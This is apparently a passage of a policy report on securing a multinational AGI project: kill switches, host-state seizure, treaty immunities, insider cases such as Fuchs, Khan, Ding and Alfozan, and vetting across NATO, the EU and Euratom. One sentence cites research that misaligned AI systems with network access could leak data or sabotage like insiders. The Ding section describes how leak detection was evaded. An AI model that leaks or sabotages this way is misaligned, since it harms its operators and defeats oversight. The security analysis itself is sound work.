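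Members would also have to trust that the hardware has no backdoor, though most of them would not have designed it. Bucknall and colleagues describe two cases in which a state let a rival see sensitive equipment or its design. Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country could inspect a foreign surveillance aircraft before it flew, to confirm that it was unarmed and carried only the agreed sensors. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Both approaches would be hard to apply to an AI processor, because its billions of transistors are much harder to inspect and its design is itself a valuable secret.

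Imperfect hardware could still delay a host that seized the model. If a host needed a year to extract the weights, it would end up with a year-old model, and the other members would have had a year to respond. The delay is much less valuable if the seized model is already AGI, which is the situation MacAskill has in mind.

### Kill switches

Kill switches protect the project's computing power better than its secrets. A kill switch could stop a host from using the seized machines while it tried to extract the weights, but it could not stop a country with many other data centres from running a copy that had already been taken off-site.

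The shutdown switches would also give each holder a means of sabotage. Suppose that any of the nine founding governments could trigger them alone, and that each had a 2% chance per year of doing so wrongly, whether through malice, a false alarm or a hacked system. If these chances were independent, the project would have a 17% chance of a wrongful shutdown each year. The 2% figure is invented, but the risk grows with every holder added. An outside state that couldn't steal the weights could still disable the project by breaking into the government with the weakest security.

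A founder could threaten to use the switch unless it received a larger share of the profits, or access to a model that the others wanted to withhold. The threat would be most credible from a member with little to lose if the project stopped.

One remedy is to require several founders to act together, which secret sharing can also enforce. In the example, requiring two would cut the yearly risk to about 1.3%. That figure assumes that governments make mistakes independently, but two allies could both act on the same false intelligence. Requiring more founders also makes it harder for honest members to act in time, particularly if they have only hours to agree that a seizure is under way.

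The project could also pause the machines rather than destroy them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes emergency pauses for the US-only project that either the technical staff or the leadership could trigger. A pause that delayed work by a few days would be a fairly weak tool for blackmail. But a host that controlled the building would have a good chance of undoing the pause, so the project would still need a more permanent remedy for an actual seizure.

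The host could also cut the cable that carries the shutdown signal. The project could guard against this by using processors that stop unless they regularly receive permission from the founders, so that an isolated site would shut itself down. That design again relies on hardware that the host can't alter. It would also let members halt the project by doing nothing. If each renewal needed approval from six founders, any four could stop the project by withholding theirs.

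MacAskill concedes that the United States might plausibly reject the switches altogether. He suggests a milder version, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the processors and can destroy only those. This limits what a blackmailer can threaten, but it also weakens the deterrent. If the United States owned half the processors and took over the project, it would keep that half whatever the others did.

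### One site or many

A project with data centres in nine countries could follow the SL5 draft's single-facility rule by building a separate weight enclave in each. But every enclave running the newest model would need a full copy of the weights, and each copy would give one more host government physical access to them and outside thieves one more target.

Putting the whole project at one site would also be dangerous, because the host would hold all of it and an enemy could destroy it with one successful attack. Military attack is already a practical concern for AI companies and their hosts. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six people familiar with the matter, reports that the war with Iran led the Emirates to reconsider how and where to build critical infrastructure, and that they are revising plans for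 a 5-gigawatt AI data centre project.

As a compromise, the project could keep the newest model's weights in one or two enclaves and use computers at other sites to run experiments and train smaller models that are less dangerous to lose. If the main host seized its enclave, the other members would still have their computers and many of the researchers, and could try to build a competing model. This gives the host a reason not to seize the enclave, but the other members would still be less secure than the host, because it would have a working model on the first day and they might need months or years to catch up.

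### What a treaty could add

International organisations commonly sign agreements with the states that host them. These agreements can make the premises inviolable, so the host's police, inspectors and court officers may not enter without the organisation's consent. They can also give staff immunity from prosecution or lawsuits by the host over their official work. MacAskill's draft treaty gives the project ownership of its models but has no clause on inviolable premises or staff immunity.

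Inviolable premises and immunity for staff would remove the host state's ordinary legal routes into a site. Without these protections, the host could enter using a tax investigation, a safety inspection or a court order in a commercial dispute, and the other members might argue for weeks about whether it was acting in good faith. If the premises were inviolable, any uninvited entry would be a clear breach, and the other members could respond at once. Immunity would protect an employee who refused a host official's demand for a password.

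The protections would also have to cover contractors, because a company working for an international body is still subject to its own country's laws. The export controls of June 2026 applied to a company's models. If a treaty protected only the project's headquarters, the host could still issue that kind of order.

Inviolability can also weaken security, because the host's counterintelligence officers couldn't freely enter the project's premises to pursue a spy, even though they might be best able to catch one. Before the first incident, the project would need rules about who can invite them in and who can waive an employee's immunity.

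The more basic weakness is that a treaty restrains a host only if the host chooses to comply. No police force can make member states obey, and a court ruling does not remove soldiers from a data centre. A government that believed control of AGI would permanently settle the balance of power might think breaking the treaty was worthwhile.

The best reply is that the other members could punish a breach. MacAskill expects that the four founders from the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold chips and the machines that make them. This gives them real leverage over the United States, but it works slowly, because a country that had seized half of the project's processors could run them for years without new supplies. The threat would do much more to deter a host that expected a long competition than one that expected to win within months.

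### OpenAI's terms for partner countries

OpenAI already places models on other countries' territory but keeps control of them. In May 2025 it launched "OpenAI for Countries", a programme to build data centres with partner governments in coordination with the US government (OpenAI, 2025). It aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

Ten days later OpenAI published a short statement on security. The company intends to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in the United States. No person or organisation may access its models, intellectual property or information systems without its direct approval. OpenAI also reviews the risks of each new model before deployment, because some may be "incompatible with certain deployment environments". It promises hardware-backed security and strong cryptography, but gives too little detail to judge whether either would protect against the host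 government.

OpenAI has since added documents on the programme's principles (September 2025) and on adapting ChatGPT to individual countries (February 2026), but the programme's page shows no newer security statement. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published in July, covers how governments may use the models rather than where the weights are kept. In the accompanying principles, OpenAI reserves the right to narrow, suspend or end a partnership over "sustained or systemic misalignment". Doing so wouldn't recover weights from a host that refused to return them.

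The United Arab Emirates is one example. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi as the programme's first partnership. According to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, eligible customers can have the model run on graphics processors inside the country, although supporting tasks such as authentication may still take place abroad. The weights must therefore be in the country at least while the model runs. At launch, only GPT-5.2 was available on these terms, and the newer GPT-5.6 family was excluded, so a government that seized the machines then would have found an older model. Versions of the company's help page list newer models but differ on which ones. One from OpenAI lists GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of its family, while OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists the whole GPT-5.6 family. The delay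 may have had commercial or technical causes.

OpenAI can set these terms because its partners are customers and hosts who don't own the weights. The founding countries of a joint project would be paying for the newest model and would expect a say in where it runs. They could still agree to host older models at most sites and keep the newest weights at one or two, which would limit the damage if any other site were seized. Under MacAskill's plan, at least one site holding the newest weights would almost certainly be in the United States, the country the safeguards were mainly designed to restrain.

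## Insider risk

A member state could get a joint project's secrets from a willing data centre employee, without seizing the data centre. Rival governments and companies could do the same, and an employee may also steal for private reasons.

### Two definitions of an insider

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. An employer shows trust by giving people access to things it values, and an insider exploits that access or intends to. Martin used to head the UK government's authority on protective security, now the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). Until 2023, the authority defined an insider similarly, as someone who exploited, or intended to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes.

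In May 2023 NPSA dropped betrayal from its definition of an insider, which now covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. The chief scientist, the cleaner and a consultant who left last year are all insiders in this sense. NPSA reserves the term "insider threat" for people who intend to cause harm or are likely to. It made the change mainly because its research showed that people with no bad intentions also cause losses, and because most definitions in the literature were already based on access. The US Department of Commerce likewise defines an insider by access, and counts harm that a person does "wittingly or unwittingly". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US government monitor AI systems with access to sensitive networks as it monitors staff, because they could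 leak information or carry out sabotage in much the same way.

How a security office defines an insider affects how it spends its budget. An office that thinks of insiders as traitors will try to find them through background checks, investigations and deterrence, and will leave everyone else more or less alone. But most traitors become traitors after they are hired. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active only after joining, when they had already passed any checks.

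A security office that defines insiders by access will assess each post by how much damage its holder could do, whoever that is, and will set limits that apply to the director as much as to a new engineer. It will also want staff to report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. But a definition that includes everyone doesn't help the office decide whom to investigate, and staff may resent rules that seem to treat them all as suspects.

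The access definition is politically easier for a multinational project because no member has to accept that its nationals are under special suspicion. Under the betrayal definition, the project has to decide whose trust counts. Suppose a Dutch engineer gives her own government a training method that it helped pay for. She has betrayed the project, but she may consider herself a loyal citizen, and her government may agree. The project's founding documents would have to establish that staff owe the project a duty of confidentiality, even against their own governments. They would also need a broader definition of harm than the US one, which covers only harm to the security of the United States. The project could then use the access definition to design its controls and the betrayal definition to decide whom to punish.

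### Why insiders act

Insiders differ in their motives, and a safeguard that stops one kind may do nothing about another.

| Type | What moves the person | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | An intelligence service or competitor offers money, status or a cause | Reporting of approaches, narrow access, attention to unexplained income |
| Coerced | Someone threatens the person, a relative or the exposure of a secret | A safe place to report the threat, protection for the family |
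| Ideological | The person believes that another country, or everyone, should have the information | Two-person control, narrow access, sometimes vetting |
| Self-interested | The person wants money, revenge or a head start for a new company | Monitoring of copying, particularly before people leave |
| Careless | The person is in a hurry or doesn't know the rules | Systems that make the mistake difficult, training |

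Real people often fit more than one row. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a foreign government's agent but, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, acquitted him on five counts of wire fraud. Prosecutors said he gave Saudi Arabia private information about its critics in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars, so he was both recruited and self-interested. Martin and Mercer avoid fixed types and place insiders on scales, such as how deliberately they act and how far an outsider directs them. They think the most dangerous insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outside power. This seems right for model weights, since a lone employee would have little use for a two-terabyte file without a buyer or a very large cluster.

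Coercion deserves more attention in a joint project than in most companies, because many of the staff would have relatives living under a government that wanted the secrets. The case of John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, shows how coercion can work. In the mid-1950s Soviet intelligence photographed him having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. It blackmailed him into spying until his arrest in 1962. Reporting the threat would have meant confessing to a crime and probably losing his job.

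Security staff usually can't tell why someone sent files outside the project. A researcher who sends files to a private account to finish work at home leaves the same trace as one who is stealing them.

### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs spied inside a weapons programme that several governments shared. He was a physicist and a member of the German Communist Party who fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 he joined Britain's atomic research and began passing its results to Soviet intelligence, and the next year he became a British subject. He was already an experienced spy when he went to the United States with the British mission to the Manhattan Project at the end of 1943. From August 1944 he worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he had legitimate access to the design of the plutonium bomb, which he gave to a Soviet courier.

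MI5, the British security service, had vetted Fuchs and given little weight to a report from Nazi German officials that he was a communist. The Americans accepted Britain's assurances about the members of its mission and did not investigate Fuchs themselves, so both governments relied on the same mistaken judgement.

Narrower access at Los Alamos might not have helped much, because Fuchs needed much of what he stole for calculations the project wanted from him. American codebreakers, rather than any workplace control, identified him in 1949 from wartime Soviet telegrams, four years after he had handed over the design. He was by then head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. That autumn he told Harwell's security officer that his father was taking a post in East Germany, which gave MI5 a pretext to question him without revealing the telegrams. He confessed in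 January 1950 and received a 14-year prison sentence.

### A. Q. Khan

Khan's case is closer in structure to a modern AI project because it involved several governments, a joint company and layers of contractors. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with centrifuges. In 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner.

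The Dutch authorities had approved Khan only for work of low sensitivity, but his employer let him visit the enrichment plant at Almelo and, in 1974, translate German design documents for an advanced centrifuge. Frits Veerman, a colleague who had seen centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, warned his superiors, to little effect. Khan left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, taking designs and the names of suppliers. He led an enrichment programme there and later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

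Dutch officials had become suspicious before he left, and his employer had moved him away from the most sensitive work. The public learned of the affair only in 1979, from German television. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but a higher court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

The Dutch may have detected A. Q. Khan in time. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to follow him. If Lubbers was right, the problem was that an allied intelligence service preferred watching a suspect to stopping him. A joint AI project could face the same conflict whenever one member's intelligence service knew about a spy and the project's security office did not.

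### Linwei Ding

Ding's case shows what an ordinary employee can take from a company with a large security staff. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, according to *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, EIN Presswire's repost of the Justice Department's announcement. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine for training models. In the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

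His job required no government clearance, so any background check was Google's own. A check in 2019 could not have found his ties to the Chinese companies, because he only became involved with them in 2022.

The first indictment, in 2024, described how he got past Google's software for detecting data leaks. He copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. A colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China, which made it look as if he was at work.

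Google noticed a further upload in December 2023 and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of the month, after he had resigned, the company learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It searched its older logs only after learning this, and found uploads going back about 19 months. The logs later helped convict him, but nobody had checked them in time to stop him.

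### Abdulrahman Alfozan

US prosecutors accuse Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room at OpenAI in San Francisco. No court has found him guilty. He joined the company as an engineer in July 2025. He had been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020, but that was an immigration decision and doesn't show that anyone judged him fit to handle secrets. As with Ding, his employer was responsible for any vetting.

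Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* describes prosecutors' account of the discovery, as set out in the criminal complaint. Alfozan was not authorised to attend the meetings in the room. In August and September he allegedly used an AI tool to find out when rooms were free and where outside partners met OpenAI staff. On 30 September staff found the recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, and installed a camera. On 5 October the camera filmed him looking behind the television. Guards found a second recorder the same day in a bag he had left in another room, along with his wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

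The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors found dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. If the account is accurate, a physical search worked, but only after weeks of recording. OpenAI has found no sign that the former engineer improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

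Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have left the motive open. Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reports that in October they suggested he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. In November they said he had often been in contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was making the recordings. But they also said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing soon afterwards, a prosecutor said Alfozan's computer had contained trade-secret material.

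Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. One of his lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the charge concerns a recording statute, not trade secrets or foreign agents, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. In a later filing, his defence denied that he had any "special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and said he had given investigators access to his phone.

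A judge released him on a $1 million bond after a hearing on 24 November. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since asked for him to be returned to custody because of his connections in Saudi Arabia. His lawyer replied that he has complied with every condition and won't flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), dated 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for more time.

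Some of the evidence about his connections is hard to interpret. Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, report that he had travelled to Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years and that a member of the royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. A spy might have this history of travel and contacts, but so might a successful engineer with family in the country and an interest in working there. A large share of the staff on a multinational project would have a similar history.

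### The main controls

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had to rethink its defences after 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden copied and leaked many classified files. Anne Neuberger, who became its chief risk officer, described the changes in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. The agency applied the access definition in practice by starting to treat every individual as a security risk. It required two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data or high-risk tasks, monitored staff for abnormal behaviour, and used independent audits to find rule violations.

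**Least privilege** means giving each person, and each program acting for them, only the access the current task requires. OpenAI's experience shows how hard this is for a research company. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that anyone with access to its main code store could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the main store contains no model weights.

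The size and disorder of such a store used to offer some protection, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An AI assistant should therefore be able to open only what the person asking needs. People also tend to keep their old access when they change jobs, so someone has to remove it regularly.

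**Two-person authorisation** works well when people can't easily choose who approves their actions. Suppose ten people out of 1,000 are disloyal. If a computer picks pairs at random, the chance that both members are disloyal is 10/1,000 × 9/999, or about one in 11,000. If people can pick their own partners, two who work for the same intelligence service will pick each other. A tired colleague who approves requests without checking them is probably a more common failure. The rule also covers only actions that need approval, so it would not have stopped Fuchs from describing a bomb from memory.

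**Monitoring** looks for behaviour that is unusual for a person or a role, such as bulk copying or a login at a strange hour. Its main difficulty is that thieves are rare, so most of the people it flags are likely to be honest. Suppose a project has 2,000 staff, including four thieves, and its software flags 80% of thieves and 2% of honest people each year. It would flag about three thieves and 40 honest people. Investigators would need to clear those 40 discreetly and fast, or the project would lose good researchers.

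If a joint project's software treated foreign calls and travel as warning signs, it would flag nearly everyone. The project would do better to monitor what people do with its data. Ding's uploads, for example, were abnormal for an engineer of any nationality.

**Independent audit** means someone outside the team, with no stake in the result, checks the logs and permissions. It matters most for administrators, who can often change the records. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, a network engineer with legitimate control of San Francisco's fibre-optic network who denied the city control over parts of it. In a multinational project, the auditors should also be independent of any single member country. For example, the project could automatically copy the logs to a second site, where auditors from several countries could read them but administrators could not alter them.

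**Safe reporting** covers both worried colleagues and people under pressure. Veerman's warning about Khan was worth more than any background check, but it depended on managers who were willing to act. Someone under pressure from their home government needs a way to report it that bypasses that government. A Korean researcher whose relatives had been threatened by Korean officials could hardly tell Korea's representative on the project's board. She would need an office with its own staff and a duty of confidentiality. The office would also have to offer useful help, such as legal support, a visa for a parent, or a temporary move to less sensitive work on full pay, because people won't report a threat if they expect to lose their career for it.

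### Do the controls work?

There is little direct evidence on insider risk. Martin and Mercer call the evidence base "flimsy" and say that many established personnel security practices have only limited empirical support. Practitioners still struggle to find reliable signs that someone is about to become an insider threat. Certain personality traits, such as narcissism, are associated with a slightly higher risk, but the difference is nearly useless for picking out a handful of people among thousands.

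Neuberger's account describes the NSA's reforms but not their results. Later cases suggest that the reforms were at best a partial success. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked for the NSA and had been taking classified material home for about two decades, including the three years after Snowden's leak. In 2017 another contractor, Reality Winner, printed a secret report and mailed it to a news outlet. When journalists asked the government about the document, an audit showed that only six people had printed it, and the FBI arrested her within days. The audit trail helped identify her but did not prevent the leak. A rival can use stolen research insights at once, so identifying the thief afterwards is of limited value except as a deterrent to others.

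Nobody knows how many insiders go undetected, because the number of known cases depends both on how many insiders there are and on how good the organisation is at finding them. A laboratory that catches one of its ten spies will report the same number of cases as a laboratory that catches its only spy. For the same reason, a rise in reported cases after new monitoring begins may mean that the monitoring is working or that the threat has grown, and a fall may mean that staff are more honest or that spies are more careful.

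The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Martin and Mercer's finding that most insiders turn after joining is based on insiders who were discovered. A trained agent who joins with hostile intentions may be harder to catch, in which case such agents are more common than the known cases suggest. Fuchs would be missing from the record if no one had decrypted the Soviet telegrams.

A project could get better evidence by testing itself. It could ask a few trusted employees to try to steal a harmless file, then record how many succeed and how long the guards take to notice. Because the project would know about every attempt, it could count the ones it missed. The results would still somewhat overstate its security, since testers don't have years to wait or a foreign intelligence service to help them. Such tests would be more useful for checking technical limits and approval rules, which either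 stop a copy or don't, than for measuring how well the project can spot a disloyal person.

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. RAND's third security level covers insiders only if no state is backing them.

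Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports the claim without any supporting evidence. Coxon knows how both companies work, but he may not have seen the results of any counterintelligence investigations, so his figure is best read as a personal opinion.

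An estimate that a company of 2,000 people has about a 90% chance of employing at least one spy isn't outlandish. A foreign service would need to recruit only one in every 870 employees on average, if its successes were independent of one another. But no published evidence shows whether the true rate is anywhere near that, and the estimate doesn't indicate what a spy could access. Knowing what a spy could access is more useful to a project's planners, because they can limit each employee's access without knowing who the spies are.

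## Vetting staff from many countries

Even a project that limits everyone's access has to let some people handle the weights, and it chooses them by vetting. A government vetting its own citizens can search its own police, court and tax records, and it knows which country they are supposed to be loyal to. For a multinational project, the records on staff would be scattered among dozens of countries, and the member countries might disagree about whom the staff should serve.

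### What vetting tests

The US criteria for a security clearance are in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD-4), which took effect in June 2017. Three of the 13 guidelines concern ties to countries: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, and foreign preference, which means acting as if one preferred another country. The others cover sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers.

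The official who decides a case, called an adjudicator, weighs all the reliable information about a person, good and bad, rather than adding up a score. Adjudicators consider how serious each episode was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was and whether it could expose the person to pressure. A single problem can be enough for a refusal, and any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. Lying on the form is itself serious because the process depends on what applicants disclose.

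Each guideline lists grounds for concern and facts that may ease the concern. For example, an engineer may have a brother who works for a foreign ministry. Her contact with him is a concern if it makes her easier to pressure, and the adjudicator should consider whether his country is known to target Americans to get secrets. The concern may fade if his job makes a conflict unlikely, or if her ties to the United States are so deep that she can be expected to put them first.

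The SEAD-4 guidelines are better at identifying weaknesses than intentions. According to the directive, there is no positive test for allegiance, only negative signs. A patient agent with sound finances and no foreign relatives could pass, and so could an honest person who is recruited three years later.

A multinational project could adopt most of these guidelines unchanged, but not the ones about allegiance and foreign ties. SEAD-4 requires unquestionable loyalty to the United States, which a Korean researcher can't offer and the other member countries wouldn't want. The project could instead ask for loyalty to its own confidentiality rules. It would also have to count an employee's own government as a possible source of foreign influence. British vetting would raise no such concern about a British engineer with British parents, but the project would need to know whether British officials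 could pressure her and whether she would report it.

### The five personnel tiers of the SL5 Standard

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adapts government vetting for private companies. It assigns every post one of five sensitivity levels based on what the holder could access, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. The company reviews these assignments every year. The draft leaves the exact boundaries between levels to a separate document.

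| Level | Checks | Monitoring | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed disclosure form, with rescreening every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same form, more frequent rescreening | More intensive | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form plus verified interviews with the person and referees | More intensive again | Two-person approval, notice of travel |
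| SenL-5 | Form and interviews, with rescreening every 13 months | Close monitoring of activity in restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's long questionnaire for clearance applicants. A company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. It might find a bankruptcy or a false degree, but it has no access to an intelligence report that the applicant met a foreign agent. Frequent rescreening helps detect changes in a person's life, such as new debts, but does little about information the company may not see.

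Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 commentary, also recommends matching the checks to the damage a person could do. Most employees of AI companies would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Companies would look more closely at the foreign contacts of people who query unreleased models or run tests on dangerous capabilities. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks, which companies could adapt from SEAD-4. Grading posts this way would also help a joint project, since nine governments might agree more easily to intrusive questions for a few dozen people than for thousands.

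### Who should vet a foreign colleague?

Under mutual recognition, each researcher's home state could do the vetting and the other members would accept the result. The home state has the police and tax records, and its officers speak the language and can interview the neighbours. They may also have intelligence files that they would never show to another country. But the home state's clearance offers no protection if that state is itself trying to steal from the project, because its officials are very unlikely to reject an agent of their own intelligence service.

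The host state could instead vet everyone who works on its territory, so that all staff at a site met the same standard. But it would know little about a newcomer's life abroad. It would also learn a great deal about other members' citizens, including their debts, affairs and illnesses, which intelligence services look for when recruiting spies. Outsiders want vetting files too. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Under MacAskill's plan, with half the computing power in the United States, host-state vetting could give Washington such files on many of the other founding members' best researchers.

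The project could also run its own vetting service, answerable to all the members. It would have no police powers and no automatic right to see national records, so without a treaty it could do little more than a private company. Its officers would also be citizens of member states, and their home intelligence services would have good reason to approach them.

In the most promising arrangement, the home state would share what it knows about a candidate, the host state would add its own checks, and a project office would decide whether to clear them. Several international bodies already work partly this way.

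### NATO: the home state clears, the host can sometimes replace it

NATO's basic security policy, known as C-M(2002)49, dates from 2002, and the allies revised it in 2020. It sets minimum standards, which each country's national security authority applies. NATO's directive on industrial security, made public in 2017, explains what happens when a contractor in one member country employs a citizen of another. Suppose an Italian company wants a French engineer to work with information graded NATO CONFIDENTIAL or higher:

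1. The company's security officer has her complete the national questionnaire and sends it to the responsible security authority.
2. The Italian authority obtains a clearance or an assurance about her from France.
3. If Italian law permits, Italy can grant the clearance itself. She must have lived in Italy for at least five consecutive years, and Italy's own records must contain nothing adverse. Italy must also ask France for an assurance that it knows of no reason to refuse her. This alternative is not available for top-secret information.
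4. The security officer briefs her, and she acknowledges her duties and the legal penalties for a leak. She may see only what her work requires.
5. If Italy later learns something adverse about her, it must tell France immediately. If France suspends or revokes her clearance, it must tell Italy immediately, and the company must cut off her access.

A joint AI project should copy the last step, because a clearance soon goes out of date if countries don't pass on bad news about the person who holds it. The directive requires them to share any adverse information, but a state may be reluctant to reveal what it learned from a secret source, or may prefer to keep watching a suspect, as the CIA reportedly did with Khan.

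A NATO clearance also does not entitle a person from an ally outside a NATO project to see that project's classified information. The countries taking part in the project control its release, even to other NATO countries.

### The EU: the home state investigates, the institution decides

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013) is meant to assure each member state that the others protect shared secrets to an equivalent level. It leaves much of the work to national law. When an official of the Council's secretariat needs access to information classified confidential or above, the secretariat sends her questionnaire to the security authority of her country of nationality. That authority investigates at least the last five years, or the last ten for top-secret access, but need not go back before she turned 18.

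If the home state's authority reports that it knows of nothing adverse about a candidate, the secretariat may authorise her access, and it can suspend the authorisation later. The home state can therefore block an appointment but can't force the institution to give anyone access. For a joint AI project, this would be better than simple mutual recognition, provided the project's office had its own information to check a home state's assurance against.

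The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) requires the Commission's staff to consent to vetting in writing, and bars anyone who refuses from posts that involve information graded confidential or above. A joint project could adopt the same rule so that staff can avoid intrusive questions by choosing less sensitive work.

### Euratom: secrecy in civil research

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is the closest of these bodies to a joint research laboratory. Six countries founded it in 1957 to develop civil nuclear energy together. They realised that joint research might produce results with military uses, so Article 24 of the Euratom Treaty sets up a security system for information that could harm the defence interests of any member.

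The Commission first gives a sensitive result a provisional grade and informs the member states, which have three months to say whether they want to keep, change or remove it. The highest grade that any of them requests then applies unless the Council unanimously changes it. One member can therefore impose secrecy on all the others. A joint AI project might find this rule useful for a training method that one government considered dangerous, but a member could also abuse it to stop a rival's companies from using the method.

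Regulation No 3 of 1958, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities, added the practical rules. Each organisation holding Euratom secrets appoints a security officer, who keeps an up-to-date list of everyone with access. Euratom can also ask national authorities to check that people in their countries are following the rules, and can take part in the checks if it thinks this necessary. Without such a power, members of a joint project would have to trust one another's standards.

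Euratom shows that countries can agree on secrecy rules for research that is mostly open. It is weaker evidence that the rules would withstand determined spying, because France developed its nuclear weapons outside Euratom and the most valuable secrets were never in the common programme.

### A right to refuse individuals

International inspectors work under a different rule, which lets states reject individuals they don't want on their territory. Under a standard safeguards agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) needs a state's consent for each inspector it proposes to send there. If the state objects, even after accepting the inspector, the agency proposes someone else. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends each member a list of inspectors, and the member has 30 days after acknowledging the list to reject any of them. The member may also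 object later, but once it has been told of an inspection, it can't seek to have anyone removed from that inspection's team.

A state can refuse staff because of intelligence it doesn't want to reveal, but it can also refuse them to obstruct the work. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors, about a third of the agency's core group in Iran. The IAEA's director general condemned the decision but could not reverse it.

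A host state in a joint AI project might reasonably demand a similar right, and would probably have that power anyway through its control of visas. A refusal would harm the project more than it would an inspectorate, which can usually send another qualified person, because the project might have only two or three people who understand a particular training method. The project could limit the damage by applying a refusal only to the host's own sites, so that the researcher could work elsewhere, and by referring repeated refusals to the governing board.

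### The weakest-member argument

The main objection to mutual recognition is that the strictest members' vetting may be wasted. The argument has three premises:

- A clearance from any member opens the door to the same information.
- Members' standards of vetting differ.
- A hostile intelligence service can choose which member to enter through.

If all three are true, the project's vetting is only as good as its weakest member's. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose eight of the nine founders would each catch 65% of hostile applicants and the ninth would catch only 20%. The average is 60%, so a hostile applicant assigned to a founder at random would have a 40% chance of getting through. One sent through the weakest founder would have an 80% chance, twice as high.

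Two spy cases give it some support. Fuchs reached Los Alamos on a British clearance that the Americans accepted. Herman Simm, a senior Estonian defence official, oversaw his country's protection of classified information, including NATO's, while working for Russian intelligence. An Estonian court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison in 2009. His case is worse than a lax background check because he was responsible for keeping spies out.

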